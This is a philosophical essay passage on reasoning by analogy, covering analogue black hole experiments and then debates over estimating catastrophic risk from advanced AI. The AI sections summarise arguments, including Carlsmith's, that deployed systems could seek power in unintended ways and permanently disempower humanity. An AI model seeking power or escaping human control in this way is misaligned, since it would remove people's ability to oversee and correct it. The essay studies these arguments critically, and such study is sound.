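People often know that a law exists without knowing what it is, and they may then still need an analogy. Todd Davies and Stuart Russell described such cases in 1987. Suppose a used car's age, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history together determine what a certain buyer will pay for it. If two cars agree on all six, she will pay the same price for both. Someone who doesn't know her formula can still work out the price of one car from the price of the other, but not without it. The conclusion is certain, provided the six factors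 really are the only ones that matter. Schaumann had no such list of everything relevant to a drug's effects when he guessed that meperidine might act like morphine.

### When the shared law is only a hope

Bartha agrees with Norton about Galileo but thinks many good analogies work differently. In these, the investigator hopes to find the fact of analogy at the end of the inquiry. Suppose someone knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and guesses that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. She hasn't first established a theorem for any number of dimensions. If she had, the result about cubes would follow from it, and she would not need the square.

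Bartha proposes two conditions instead. The source must clearly connect the known similarities to the inferred feature, through a cause, a proof, an explanation or a strong correlation. There must also be no compelling reason to think the connection could not extend to the target. For the rectangle, the connection is a proof. If two adjacent sides add up to c and one of them is x, the area is x(c − x), and calculus shows that this is largest when x is half of c, which makes a square. The proof uses a formula for area, a fixed perimeter and a method for finding a maximum. Boxes have counterparts of all three, so the guess about cubes is worth pursuing.

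Bartha's test considers the factors critical to the connection in the source. At least one must have a counterpart known to be present in the target, and none may have a counterpart known to be absent. An analogy that passes shows only that its conclusion is a serious possibility.

This makes the test rather easy to pass when people know little about the target, since they can't know that a critical factor is missing. Reid's argument would have passed in 1785, because sunlight is critical to life on earth and reaches the other planets, and nobody knew whether those planets lacked air or water. Bartha can accept this, because he is describing when to investigate. In his encyclopedia entry on analogy, he concedes that his model may be too permissive even for that purpose.

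Bartha's best example against Norton is an analogy that failed. Hot gases give off light at sharp frequencies, which appear as bright lines in a spectrum. In the nineteenth century, George Stokes and George Johnstone Stoney suggested that atoms might produce these lines the way a tuning fork or vibrating string produces notes. A string sounds at whole-number multiples of its lowest frequency, so physicists searched the spectra for whole-number ratios.

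In 1871 Stoney found some. Three of hydrogen's four main visible lines have frequencies in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32, just as if they were overtones of a single deep note. But the remaining line falls at 30.24 on the same scale. In 1885 Johann Balmer published a formula that fits all four, according to which the frequencies are proportional to

1/4 − 1/n², where n is 3, 4, 5 or 6.

Setting n to 3, 4 and 6 gives exactly 20 : 27 : 32, and setting it to 5 gives the line that doesn't fit. The whole-number ratios were therefore a by-product of a different pattern, which quantum mechanics later explained by the differences between an atom's energy levels, not by overtones.

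Bartha thinks the acoustical analogy was good until evidence contradicted it. Vibration explains the sharp frequencies of a tuning fork, atoms also have sharp frequencies, and nobody knew of any reason atoms could not vibrate in a similar way. On Norton's account, the inference was unwarranted because nobody had evidence for the shared fact apart from the analogy. Bartha considers this a fault in the account because it implies that a reasonable line of research was unjustified.

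But whether this is a fault depends on what the analogy is for. Stoney had enough reason to measure spectra, and Bartha never claimed that his tests guarantee a true conclusion. Anyone deciding what to believe about atoms before the measurements came in would have done better to follow Norton and ask for independent evidence of a shared law. Galileo had such evidence in the behaviour of light, but Stoney had nothing comparable.

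### Objects of which there is only one

In *The Argument from Design* (1968), Richard Swinburne answered Hume's complaint about singular causes by pointing to successful sciences. If we could learn nothing about the origin of an object that is the only known one of its kind, he argued, cosmology and physical anthropology could not exist. Cosmologists know of only one universe, and anthropologists of only one human race, yet both reach well-tested conclusions about how these things developed. Swinburne added that whether an object is unique depends on how we describe it. The universe is the only universe, but it can also be described as a collection of bodies spread through space, and so can the solar system.

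This is a good answer to anyone who rejects all reasoning about one-off objects. It helps Cleanthes less, because the sciences study such objects by comparing features of them with things observed elsewhere. Astronomers find the line pattern of hydrogen in the light of distant galaxies, shifted towards longer wavelengths than in a laboratory, and infer that most of these galaxies are moving away from us. They don't need a second universe for this comparison. Anthropologists date bones using rates of radioactive decay that physicists have measured, and they compare human genes with those of other apes.

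Cosmologists can also check what their theories imply. In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman calculated that a hot early universe would have left faint radiation everywhere, at about five degrees above absolute zero. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported such radiation at about three and a half degrees.

Cleanthes would need a comparable connection between order and minds, and some reason to think it held when the universe began. The minds he knows of belong to creatures with bodies, who rearrange existing materials. The success of cosmology doesn't supply such a connection, though Swinburne defends one with further arguments.

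### Black holes in the laboratory

Cosmologists can observe the universe, but physicists have also been trying to use an analogy to support a prediction that nobody can check. That is a harder test for the shared-law view.

In 1975 Stephen Hawking calculated that quantum effects near a black hole's horizon, the boundary from inside which no light can escape, should make the black hole give off a faint thermal glow. Larger black holes should have colder glows. For the black holes that astronomers can detect, the glow would be millions of times colder than the radiation that Penzias and Wilson found, and too faint to pick out against it.

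The calculation also has a weak point, called the trans-Planckian problem. Gravity stretches light as it climbs away from the horizon, so when we trace the glow back to where it started, its wavelength is far shorter than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Physicists expect the theories that Hawking used to break down at that scale.

In 1981 William Unruh proposed studying sound in a moving fluid as a stand-in system, an accessible system that scientists study to learn about one they can't observe. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, illustrate the idea with a bath that has a loudspeaker beneath the plughole. If the water drains faster than sound travels through it, sound from the speaker can't travel up into the bath. Physicists call such a system a dumb hole, using "dumb" to mean mute.

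The resemblance is mathematically exact in the respect that matters. The path of sound through the fluid depends on a quantity with the same form as one that governs light near a black hole:

- in the fluid, c_s² − v²
- near the black hole, c² − 2GM/r

Here c_s is the speed of sound, v is the speed of the fluid, c is the speed of light, G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is the black hole's mass and r is the distance from its centre. If experimenters could make v vary with distance as √(2GM/r) does, on a suitable scale, the two expressions would match. Each horizon lies where its expression equals zero, which in the fluid is where v equals c_s. Unruh repeated Hawking's calculation for the fluid and found that its horizon should emit faint thermal sound.

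The fluid has its own version of the trans-Planckian problem. The calculation treats it as continuous, but a real fluid consists of atoms, and the equations fail at wavelengths shorter than the gaps between them. If a real dumb hole emits the predicted sound, this failure evidently doesn't prevent the effect in the fluid.

In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the effect in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum system. The theory implies that quanta of sound arise in pairs, one on each side of the horizon, and he measured the quantum correlation between the partners rather than the hiss directly. Nobody could do this with a black hole, because one partner would be inside it. Other groups have used water tanks, where they have to stimulate the effect by sending waves in. By early 2019 no demonstration of the full effect had been both uncontested and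 repeated.

### The argument that this confirms Hawking radiation

Even if the laboratory results from cold gas are sound, they may not apply to black holes. In *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, Thébault (2016) distinguishes an experiment's internal validity, which is whether its result is true of the system tested, from its external validity, which is whether the result applies to the systems the experimenters want to understand. Many experiments have external validity for places nobody can visit. To learn how well the earth's core conducts heat, researchers squeezed iron between diamonds and heated it with lasers until it matched the conditions in a planet's core. That result applies to the core because there is independent evidence that the core is mostly iron. The cold-gas experiments can't be applied to black holes on the same grounds, because black holes don't contain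 cold gas.

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, offer a different link. They use four statements:

- X: physics at extremely short wavelengths makes no significant difference to Hawking's effect, in any kind of system.
- A: the model of the fluid is adequate.
- M: Hawking's model of the black hole is adequate.
- E: the laboratory detects the effect.

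They assume that X is neither certain nor impossible, that A and M are each more probable if X is true, and that E is more probable if A is true. It follows that P(M | E) > P(M). Detecting the effect (E) supports the fluid model (A), which supports X, which supports the black hole model (M).

This proof does not rely on the shared equations. If no X connected the two models, the authors say, the experiment would not change the probability of M. They believe in X because of a calculation that Unruh and Ralf Schützhold published in 2005, which shows that under certain conditions the details of short-wavelength physics hardly affect the result.

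Suppose, for illustration, that X has a probability of 0.6, and that M has a probability of 0.9 if X is true and 0.1 if it is false. Before any experiment, the probability of M is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.58. If each detection is 1.9 times as likely when X is true as when it is false, one detection raises the probability of M to about 0.69, and detections in four different media raise it to about 0.86. However many experiments succeed, it can never exceed 0.9, because they affect the probability of M only by changing the probability of X. Dardashti and colleagues prove that there is always such a ceiling.

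They also prove that, if X is more likely than not, physicists learn less about black holes from an experiment the more confident they already are in the model of the fluid. Other things being equal, physicists would therefore learn more from superfluid helium-3, whose physics is less well understood, than from a condensate.

### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Crowther and colleagues think that this argument begs the question. Laboratory experiments can show that anything our theory of black holes accurately describes will radiate. But physicists wanted to find out whether the theory accurately describes actual black holes, and they can't learn that from an experiment on a fluid. Crowther and colleagues contrast this case with a pendulum and an electrical circuit, which obey the same equation of oscillation. Physicists can use that equation to draw conclusions about one from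 the other because anyone can test both.

They make the same complaint about the probabilities. They argue that by letting M depend on X, Dardashti and colleagues have already assumed that black holes probably belong in the same class as the fluids. Otherwise physicists could become ever more certain that black holes radiate "without ever looking at a black hole". They compare a philosopher who thinks that anything organised in the right way is conscious with one who doubts it. Observing thousands of conscious humans should not persuade the doubter that the population of China, taken as a whole, is conscious.

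The charge of circularity seems too strong, because we can say that M is more probable if X is true without assuming M. The trans-Planckian problem is one known way Hawking's model could fail, so evidence that resolves it should support the model somewhat. But the objection does show how much the conclusion depends on the probabilities chosen. Someone who doubts that the theory behind Hawking's model applies to black holes at all might give M a probability of 0.2 if X is true and 0.05 if it is false. With X still at 0.6, M starts at 0.14, and work on fluids could never raise it above 0.2.

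X may be two claims, one about fluids and one about black holes. Perhaps short wavelengths don't matter in fluids because of something about atoms, but do matter in black holes because of something about space and time. Experiments on fluids would then support only the claim about fluids. In Norton's terms, X is the fact of analogy, so the argument needs evidence for X apart from the analogy. Galileo had the laws of light, which people had tested on many kinds of objects, while the case for X depends on Unruh and Schützhold's calculation.

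Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, point out that the result of this calculation holds only if, among other conditions, the outgoing particles begin in their lowest energy state near the horizon. Unruh and Schützhold themselves described exceptions that did not look unphysical, and called it an open empirical question whether the conditions hold for black holes. Crowther and colleagues add that the calculation requires a preferred frame of reference at the Planck scale, and that ordinary experiments make such a frame unlikely. Nappo and Cangiotti conclude that X should start with a much lower probability than Dardashti and colleagues give it. If X starts at 0.05 and the other numbers in the first example stay the same, one detection raises the probability of M only from 0.14 to about 0.17.

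Nappo and Cangiotti think that dumb holes can give limited but real support to conclusions about black holes, and reject the view that they can't confirm anything. They treat the inference as a material analogy of Hesse's kind, like the step from a drug's effect on mice to its effect on people. Dardashti and colleagues had denied that the analogy was material, because they found no physical property that the two systems share. Nappo and Cangiotti's middle position seems the most reasonable of the three, but "limited" covers a wide range, and choosing a number within it still depends on judgements about black holes that no fluid can test.

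Observations of a black hole could change this. Crowther and colleagues accept that dumb holes could serve as ordinary experiments on black holes if anyone detected Hawking radiation directly. Small black holes would be hotter than large ones, and some may have formed in the early universe, so astronomers have used the Fermi space telescope to search for bursts of radiation from them.

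## The objection pressed against arguments about advanced AI

Critics of arguments about advanced AI complain, much as Crowther and colleagues do about black holes, that people are using reasoning about other things to become confident about something nobody has examined. The critics can say that nobody knows enough to call a catastrophe likely or unlikely, and that vivid comparisons and long arguments disguise this, without having to claim that advanced AI would be safe.

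### Hume against the armchair

One version of the objection, from 2023, comes directly from Hume and has two premises. The first is that people learn what causes what only from experience, so they reason badly about causes they have little experience of. The second is that history shows societies develop in ways too complicated for anyone to foresee. Whether a superintelligence would destroy humanity is a question of cause and effect, so nobody can answer it by thought alone, as they can work out that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Answering it would take experience, and nobody has watched a superintelligence do anything.

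The critics cite Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. When an interviewer on the 80,000 Hours podcast said that his conclusions about AI progress seemed unintuitive, Davidson agreed that they sounded crazy but explained why he believed them. He argued that the brain is a physical system, so people will probably build machines that can do what it does. They can then make those machines more efficient, design better ones, build more of them and run them day and night. Davidson said that after thinking about these arguments for a few years, he found it hard to imagine a future that wasn't very strange, but a follower of Hume would object that those years gave him no experience of what the arguments describe.

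This criticism is a little harsh on Davidson. He was writing mainly about how soon and how fast AI would advance, not about extinction, and he did appeal to experience, citing seventy years of computers and a decade in which researchers had found that adding computing power worked very well. The criticism fits an earlier report of his better. There he imagined someone who went into isolation when AI research began and heard only how many researchers and how much computing power the field had each year, and that nobody had yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He then asked how probable this person should think it was that AGI would arrive by a certain date. This method involves almost no study of actual machines, though Davidson himself lists the missing evidence as a weakness.

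The critics rely on passages other than the fairy-land one. They cite a passage of Hume's *Treatise* on how we learn about causes, and his remark that we never get a step beyond our own perceptions, even when we send our imagination to the limits of the universe. They also cite his advice in the essay "Of Commerce" that people making plans should not connect "too long a chain of consequences", because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning.

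These passages don't support the objection equally well. The remark about perceptions applies to bread as much as to superintelligence, so it gives no special reason to distrust arguments about AI. The advice in "Of Commerce" concerns particular affairs, such as a scheme in trade or politics, and Hume adds that reasoning about general subjects can hardly be too fine if it is correct. The fairy-land passage would have supported the critics better, because there Hume at least tries to say where familiar analogies stop working.

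The premise about history is harder to answer. Davidson pointed out that hunter-gatherers did not foresee empires, and that feudal market traders did not foresee how technology would change the world. He took this as a reason not to dismiss strange predictions. The critics reply that no blacksmith in 1450 could have predicted the semiconductor, so the same history suggests that detailed predictions, strange or not, will usually be wrong. The economist Tyler Cowen argues similarly but is more thoroughly agnostic.

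The critics' appeal to failed predictions is itself an argument from analogy. It infers that people today will fail to foresee how AI will develop because people in the past failed to foresee how technology would. The critics also cite atomic bombs and engineered pandemics as historical analogues that make some fears of extinction reasonable. So they can't consistently hold that familiar cases give no support to conclusions about advanced AI, though they can hold the more defensible view that some comparisons have more evidence behind them than others.

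The objection also includes a positive claim about superintelligence. If knowledge comes from observation, even a very intelligent machine could not work out how to build deadly nanomachines by thinking alone. It would have to run experiments and gather data, which would slow it down. This is plausible, but how much it would slow down depends on how many experiments it could run and how much it could learn from past ones. We can't determine either from Hume's theory of knowledge.

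The conclusion the critics draw is that people should be less certain, not that they should relax. Somebody who gives a catastrophe a probability of 95% should come down, but somebody who gives it one in a million may have to go up. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that future evidence will justify a probability of 5%. Even if the probability would be zero in every other case, theirs must already be at least

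0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005,

or half a percent. A very low estimate therefore requires confidence about what the evidence will turn out to be, and on the critics' own premises nobody has much of that.

### Pictures that pass for models

People have compared advanced AI to an alien species, an engineered virus, the sorcerer's apprentice and an octopus that we have to imagine from its sea-snail ancestors. A critic objected in 2024 that such analogies establish almost nothing about how real AI systems would work, yet leave listeners with the impression that the speaker has a specific and credible model of them. Listeners can get this impression even if the speaker only meant to illustrate a point.

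Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, repeated a suggestion she had heard on an art podcast that training an AI may be like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal is charming when small, but it could tear off your face when it grows up, even if you treat it well. The critic asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a well-raised animal can turn on the people who raised it. To show that an AI is likely to do this, Cotra would need some reason to think it is more like the chimpanzee than the dog.

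Hesse's causal condition shows what such a reason would look like. A chimpanzee raised in a family home stays dangerous because much of its temperament is inherited. Golden retrievers are gentle partly because breeders selected for gentleness over many generations. To choose between these analogies, we need to know whether developers shape an AI's dispositions as thoroughly as breeders shaped the dog's, or only train good behavior into a system that already has other tendencies. Only evidence about AI training can settle that. The critic similarly thinks people have no good reason to prefer comparisons with human evolution to comparisons with learning during a person's life.

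The critic also thinks people apply their standards selectively. Cotra rejects the comparison between AI and Google Maps because engineers wrote code for what Google Maps does, and nobody writes an AI's behaviour that way. This is a good objection because it identifies a difference in how the two come to behave as they do. The critic wants people who worry about AI to look for such differences in the chimpanzee comparison as well.

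He recommends relying on detailed arguments about AI itself. Defenders of analogy reply that his own forecast, which extrapolates current trends, also depends on comparisons. He allows one use of analogy as evidence, which is to collect all the relevant past cases, including counterexamples, and see how often the outcome occurred. With animals, this would mean counting the dogs, horses and parrots that people have raised as well as the chimpanzees. The result would still depend on which animals were considered relevant to AI.

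### The missing reference class

This difficulty is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case against estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024). They say a forecaster can persuade a sceptic of a probability only by citing the record of similar cases, deriving the number from a trustworthy theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

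Car insurers have records of how often drivers of a certain age in a certain city crash, and switching to another reasonable set of drivers might change their estimate by a fifth. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these gives any evidence about a forecaster's main uncertainties, which are whether people will build a superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. Several reference classes fitted the school in the lighthouse, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none fits extinction from AI well enough to give a number.

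Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a uniquely correct reference class, so the difference between a car crash and human extinction caused by AI is one of degree. They also accept that an unprecedented disaster can have a calculable probability. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. They can work out how frequency falls with size, extend that relation to larger asteroids, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Asteroid impacts are therefore a strong example for the shared-law view. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable relation for technological progress or for governments' attempts to control it.

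The remaining option is to rely on judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters gave 1% or less.

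Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record of ordinary forecasts is very little evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events, which would make it a poor basis for deciding whom to trust about them. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does the same, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event ten thousand times its real probability. If each forecasts a separate set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead on a standard score. If both answered the same questions, it would take something like a hundred thousand, which is still more than anyone is likely to collect.

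In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) nevertheless uses reference classes to estimate a starting probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. The estimate ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. The top of that range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, which rather supports Narayanan and Kapoor. However, Freitas Groff also finds that most of the classes do not make doom more likely than not, and that together they give a reason for concern that doesn't depend on speculation. The range is too wide to determine how much a government should spend, but it does count against near certainty of extinction.

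Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy and don't object to private companies or academics making such forecasts. They think a government that restricts what people can do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess isn't one, even if it is stated as a precise number. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who already think AI is very powerful are more likely to study it or make forecasts about it. That is a fair reason to suspect bias, but without a reference class nobody can measure the bias and correct for it.

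### Defining what nobody can conceive

In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, we can't currently conceive of it. He doesn't think we can, and this difficulty arises before any attempt at an estimate. The phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is only a placeholder for a missing definition.

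Fearon worries about arguments in which one side can fill that place with anything. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. Suppose a superintelligence could break into a country's nuclear command system. The country could disconnect the system from outside networks, but then perhaps the AI could brainwash the officers who run it. Suppose instead that the AI invents a perfect missile defence. The country's enemies could smuggle small nuclear devices across its border, as smugglers do with drugs, but then perhaps the AI could detect all smuggling. If the AI may have any power that physics allows, no defence will ever be good enough, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research immediately, by force if necessary.

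He suggests starting with what a superintelligence could not do. It could not travel faster than light. If a general chose a line of attack by tossing a coin in a private room, the superintelligence could not know the result before the order went out. It could not be certain whether two countries would be at war in a given year, because the outcome depends on too many small events that it can't observe. To get its inventions built, it would also have to get a great many people and organisations with conflicting interests to change what they do.

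These limits are more useful than the placeholder, and most of them don't depend on a superintelligence resembling anything familiar. The laws of physics apply to whatever people build. Fearon does sometimes use analogies, though. His answer to perfect missile defence compares nuclear devices to drugs, and someone could object that a country might search much harder for nuclear devices than for drugs.

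Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Fearon's question and say that he seems to use it to discount the danger of misaligned AI. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. This is plainly right as a point of logic. But Fearon's chapter is about whether AGI would allow one state to escape another's nuclear weapons, and he says he has no considered views on AI systems that threaten security through their own agency.

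The example of viruses also supports Fearon more than those who use it acknowledge. People in 1600 could not have put a sensible probability on a viral weapon, because they had no idea what a virus was. They would have been wrong to call it improbable, but they had no grounds for calling it probable either. They did know that disease spread and killed people, and they could act on that by keeping away from the sick.

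### Six premises and their product

Some arguments about AI proceed by explicit steps and put little weight on comparisons. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls the comparison with other species suggestive but "far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that people, unlike the apes, will control much of how AI develops.

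His main argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power would help. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
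|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power in such ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
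| This will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2021 Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. He never claimed much precision. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood.

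The length of a six-step argument about the unknown is no further reason to lower its final probability, even for a follower of Hume who dislikes such arguments, because multiplying the probabilities of the steps has already reduced 65% to 5%. Someone who then halves the 5% because the argument is long is counting the same weakness twice. The critic has to say which of the probabilities is too high, or why nobody could judge them. Carlsmith partly concedes the second objection, saying he has a sense that visions of the future of this type generally turn out to be wrong, and that he mostly discusses these issues with people who already worry about them.

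An opposing reply is that dividing a claim into stages can make it look less likely than it is. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. People are often reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability. If they give 80% to each of ten premises that deserve 98%, they end up with about 11% instead of about 82%.

People may also fail to suppose, when they come to a later premise, that the earlier ones have turned out true. Suppose three safeguards protect against a dangerous AI, and that making AI safe is either hard or easy, with equal probability. If it is hard, each safeguard fails 90% of the time, and if it is easy, each fails 10% of the time. Taken alone, each safeguard has an even chance of failing, so a careless forecaster would multiply 0.5 by itself and get 12.5% for all three. The correct figure is

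(0.5 × 0.9³) + (0.5 × 0.1³) = 0.365,

nearly three times as high. The failure of one safeguard is evidence that the problem is hard, which makes the others more likely to fail.

As with the bicycle thief, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the probability of this kind of catastrophe, though he would add only a percentage point or two.

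He tried to correct for the number of stages by restating the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He gives this agreement little weight because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also notes that a short argument can leave conditions unstated that a longer one would spell out. Having few steps is therefore no reason to trust an estimate more, and this applies to reassuring arguments as well. "AI will stay safe because developers will notice problems and fix them" sounds like a single step, but it requires developers to notice every serious problem, know how to fix it, and do so in time.

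### When the argument itself may be flawed

Even careful probabilities for each premise leave out the chance that the whole argument is mistaken, perhaps because it uses a bad analogy or a confused concept. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg offered a way to include this in a 2010 paper on estimating the risk of unlikely disasters. If X is the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(X | sound) P(sound) + P(X | flawed) P(flawed).

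The probability that an argument gives for X is only P(X | sound), the probability if the argument is sound. Suppose an argument gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.9, but there is only an even chance that the argument is sound. If it is flawed, suppose the probability is 0.01. Then

P(X) = (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.01 × 0.5) = 0.455.

A critic who thinks an argument is as likely to be right as worthless should still be alarmed by it, because that doubt halves confidence in the conclusion but leaves it far from zero.

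The formula limits reassuring arguments in the same way. Suppose someone argues that AI is a tool like a pocket calculator, so the chance of catastrophe is only 0.001. If we are 90% sure the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 0.1 if it weren't, the total risk is (0.001 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.0109. That is about eleven times the figure in the argument, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Someone who claims a lower risk therefore has to be more certain of their reasoning.

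Narayanan and Kapoor have a good objection to treating the result as a measurement. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that our final probabilities have to account for the chance that our risk estimates are wrong, and they call this reasonable. But no model can supply the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. Those numbers have to come from elsewhere, so in their view anyone who follows Bostrom's advice ends up with a guess.

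We can still see how much depends on the guess. In the example that gave 0.455, P(X | flawed) could be anything from 0 to 1, so the total must lie between 0.45 and 0.95. Someone who is only 10% sure that the argument is sound gets a range from 0.09 to 0.99, which is hardly informative. Their estimate then depends almost entirely on how likely they would think a catastrophe was if they had never heard the argument.

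## The defence of analogy in reasoning about advanced AI

People who defend analogies about advanced AI make four independent arguments: that nobody can think without analogies, that an analogy should be judged by the point it is used to make, that one known case proves that something is possible, and that other species show how greater capability can bring control. Barnett's readers made several of these arguments in reply to *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), in which he asked why Ajeya Cotra compared AI to a baby chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever.

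### Whether anyone can do without analogies

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter holds that nobody can think without analogy. One reader applied this to the sentence "AI runs on computer chips". People understand it from their experience with other things that run on chips, and that experience will help them in some ways and mislead them in others.

If Hofstadter is right, Barnett can't avoid analogies. But Hofstadter's claim covers bad reasoning, such as astrology, as well as good, so it gives no reason to trust the comparison with chimpanzees. Hofstadter also uses the word "analogy" very broadly. He counts recognising an unfamiliar object as a chair, much as Hume counted expecting today's loaf to nourish us. Barnett objects more narrowly to making a conclusion about AI depend on a comparison. A chemistry student, for example, may picture gas molecules as tiny billiard balls, but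 her measurement of how pressure rises with temperature doesn't depend on that picture.

The argument does work against a total ban on analogies. Barnett writes that people should "largely stop relying on analogies", and early readers quoted a version of that sentence without "largely". He has since added that he doesn't oppose every analogy.

A reader objected that Barnett uses a hidden analogy himself. Barnett expects AIs to be "born directly into our society, deliberately shaped by us", and to work with people and befriend hundreds of millions of them. The reader said this makes people think of children, so constant contact with AIs sounds reassuring, because spending a lot of time with a child is usually good for the child's character. The same contact would have sounded alarming if the paragraph had opened with inscrutable minds that had learned from a great deal of text about manipulating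 people. The reader thought a hidden analogy was worse than an open one because people may mistake it for a technical argument.

Barnett replied that he had offered the passage as a picture of what he expects, separate from his argument, and he added a warning to make this clearer. That reply is fair but incomplete, because he also calls the picture a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". David Manheim, commenting on the post, asked what "straightforward" meant. He suspected that Barnett was relying on a feeling that straight lines are simpler than curves or jumps. He called this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", and said that when an analogy is explicit, people at least know what the argument is.

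He is right that an open analogy is easier to check. If someone compares AI to a chimpanzee, a critic can immediately ask what makes chimpanzees dangerous and whether AI systems have it too. A critic of the phrase "born into our society" first has to notice that it compares AI to a child. But this helps only people who check, and an open analogy can leave everyone else with as vivid a picture as a hidden one.

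Both sides could test a passage by removing its suggestive words and seeing what remains. Removing "born" and "friendship" from Barnett's picture still leaves the claims that developers train AI on human writing, that customers will prefer systems they can trust, and that regulation will increase. People can look for evidence about each claim without comparing AI to children. Even if all three are true, advanced AI might not be safe, and Barnett himself says that plenty could still go wrong.

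Some defenders value analogies for persuasion. Chris Leong argued in a comment on Barnett's post that most people need something concrete, so a side that gave up analogies would lose the public debate. This may well be true, but it would be equally true for a side that was wrong about AI.

### Judging an analogy by its point

Another reader thought Barnett was wrong to ask whether AI is more like aliens or more like today's language models. On this view, critics should ask what point the speaker is making and whether the two things are alike in the respect that matters to it. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and Shakespeare compared a person to a summer's day. Somebody had recently compared language models to mattresses, and it would be silly to object that people can't sleep on a language model, since the comparison wasn't about sleeping.

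The essay *exposition and guidance by analogy* gives a similar account of the statement that light is a wave. A careful speaker means that light is a wave in the way that water waves are, not that light is like water. In Hesse's terms, the speaker is pointing to a vertical relation, the way the parts of a wave depend on each other, and the wetness of water is irrelevant to it.

This standard explains why a comparison can support one conclusion but not another. Comparing AI to visiting aliens works fairly well for arguing that a fluent, friendly manner is poor evidence of what a mind wants, because a being could learn to talk like us without sharing our history. It works badly for arguing that people would have no time to prepare, because aliens might arrive fully formed, while developers build AI in stages and can test each one. It also works badly for arguing that AI wouldn't understand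 human concepts, because developers train language models on human writing, and aliens would have had no such training.

Barnett agreed that any of these comparisons can help or mislead, depending on the argument, but he complained that people challenge some more than others. He met much more resistance when he compared AI to domesticated animals than he thought he would have met with aliens, although people have never seen an alien. The other reader suggested that people might have just disagreed with his point. Someone else defended the alien comparison as an open admission of ignorance, whereas comparing future AI to current models tempts people to assume that current patterns will continue. Barnett doubted that it conveys only ignorance, because the word "alien" also makes him think of ruthless Hollywood creatures. I expect many other people make the same association.

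The standard also depends on the speaker having one point and keeping to it. Leong thought Cotra's chimpanzee analogy was useful because many people assume that an AI will turn out well if its developers treat it like a well-raised child, and the chimpanzee is a reminder that upbringing isn't everything. Barnett accepted that appearances can deceive but saw no strong reason to think they do with AI. These positions are compatible. The problem arises when a speaker lets an audience believe that good training will probably fail, then says under questioning only that it could. Asking the speaker to state the point in one sentence, without the analogy, makes this shift harder.

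### What the human brain proves

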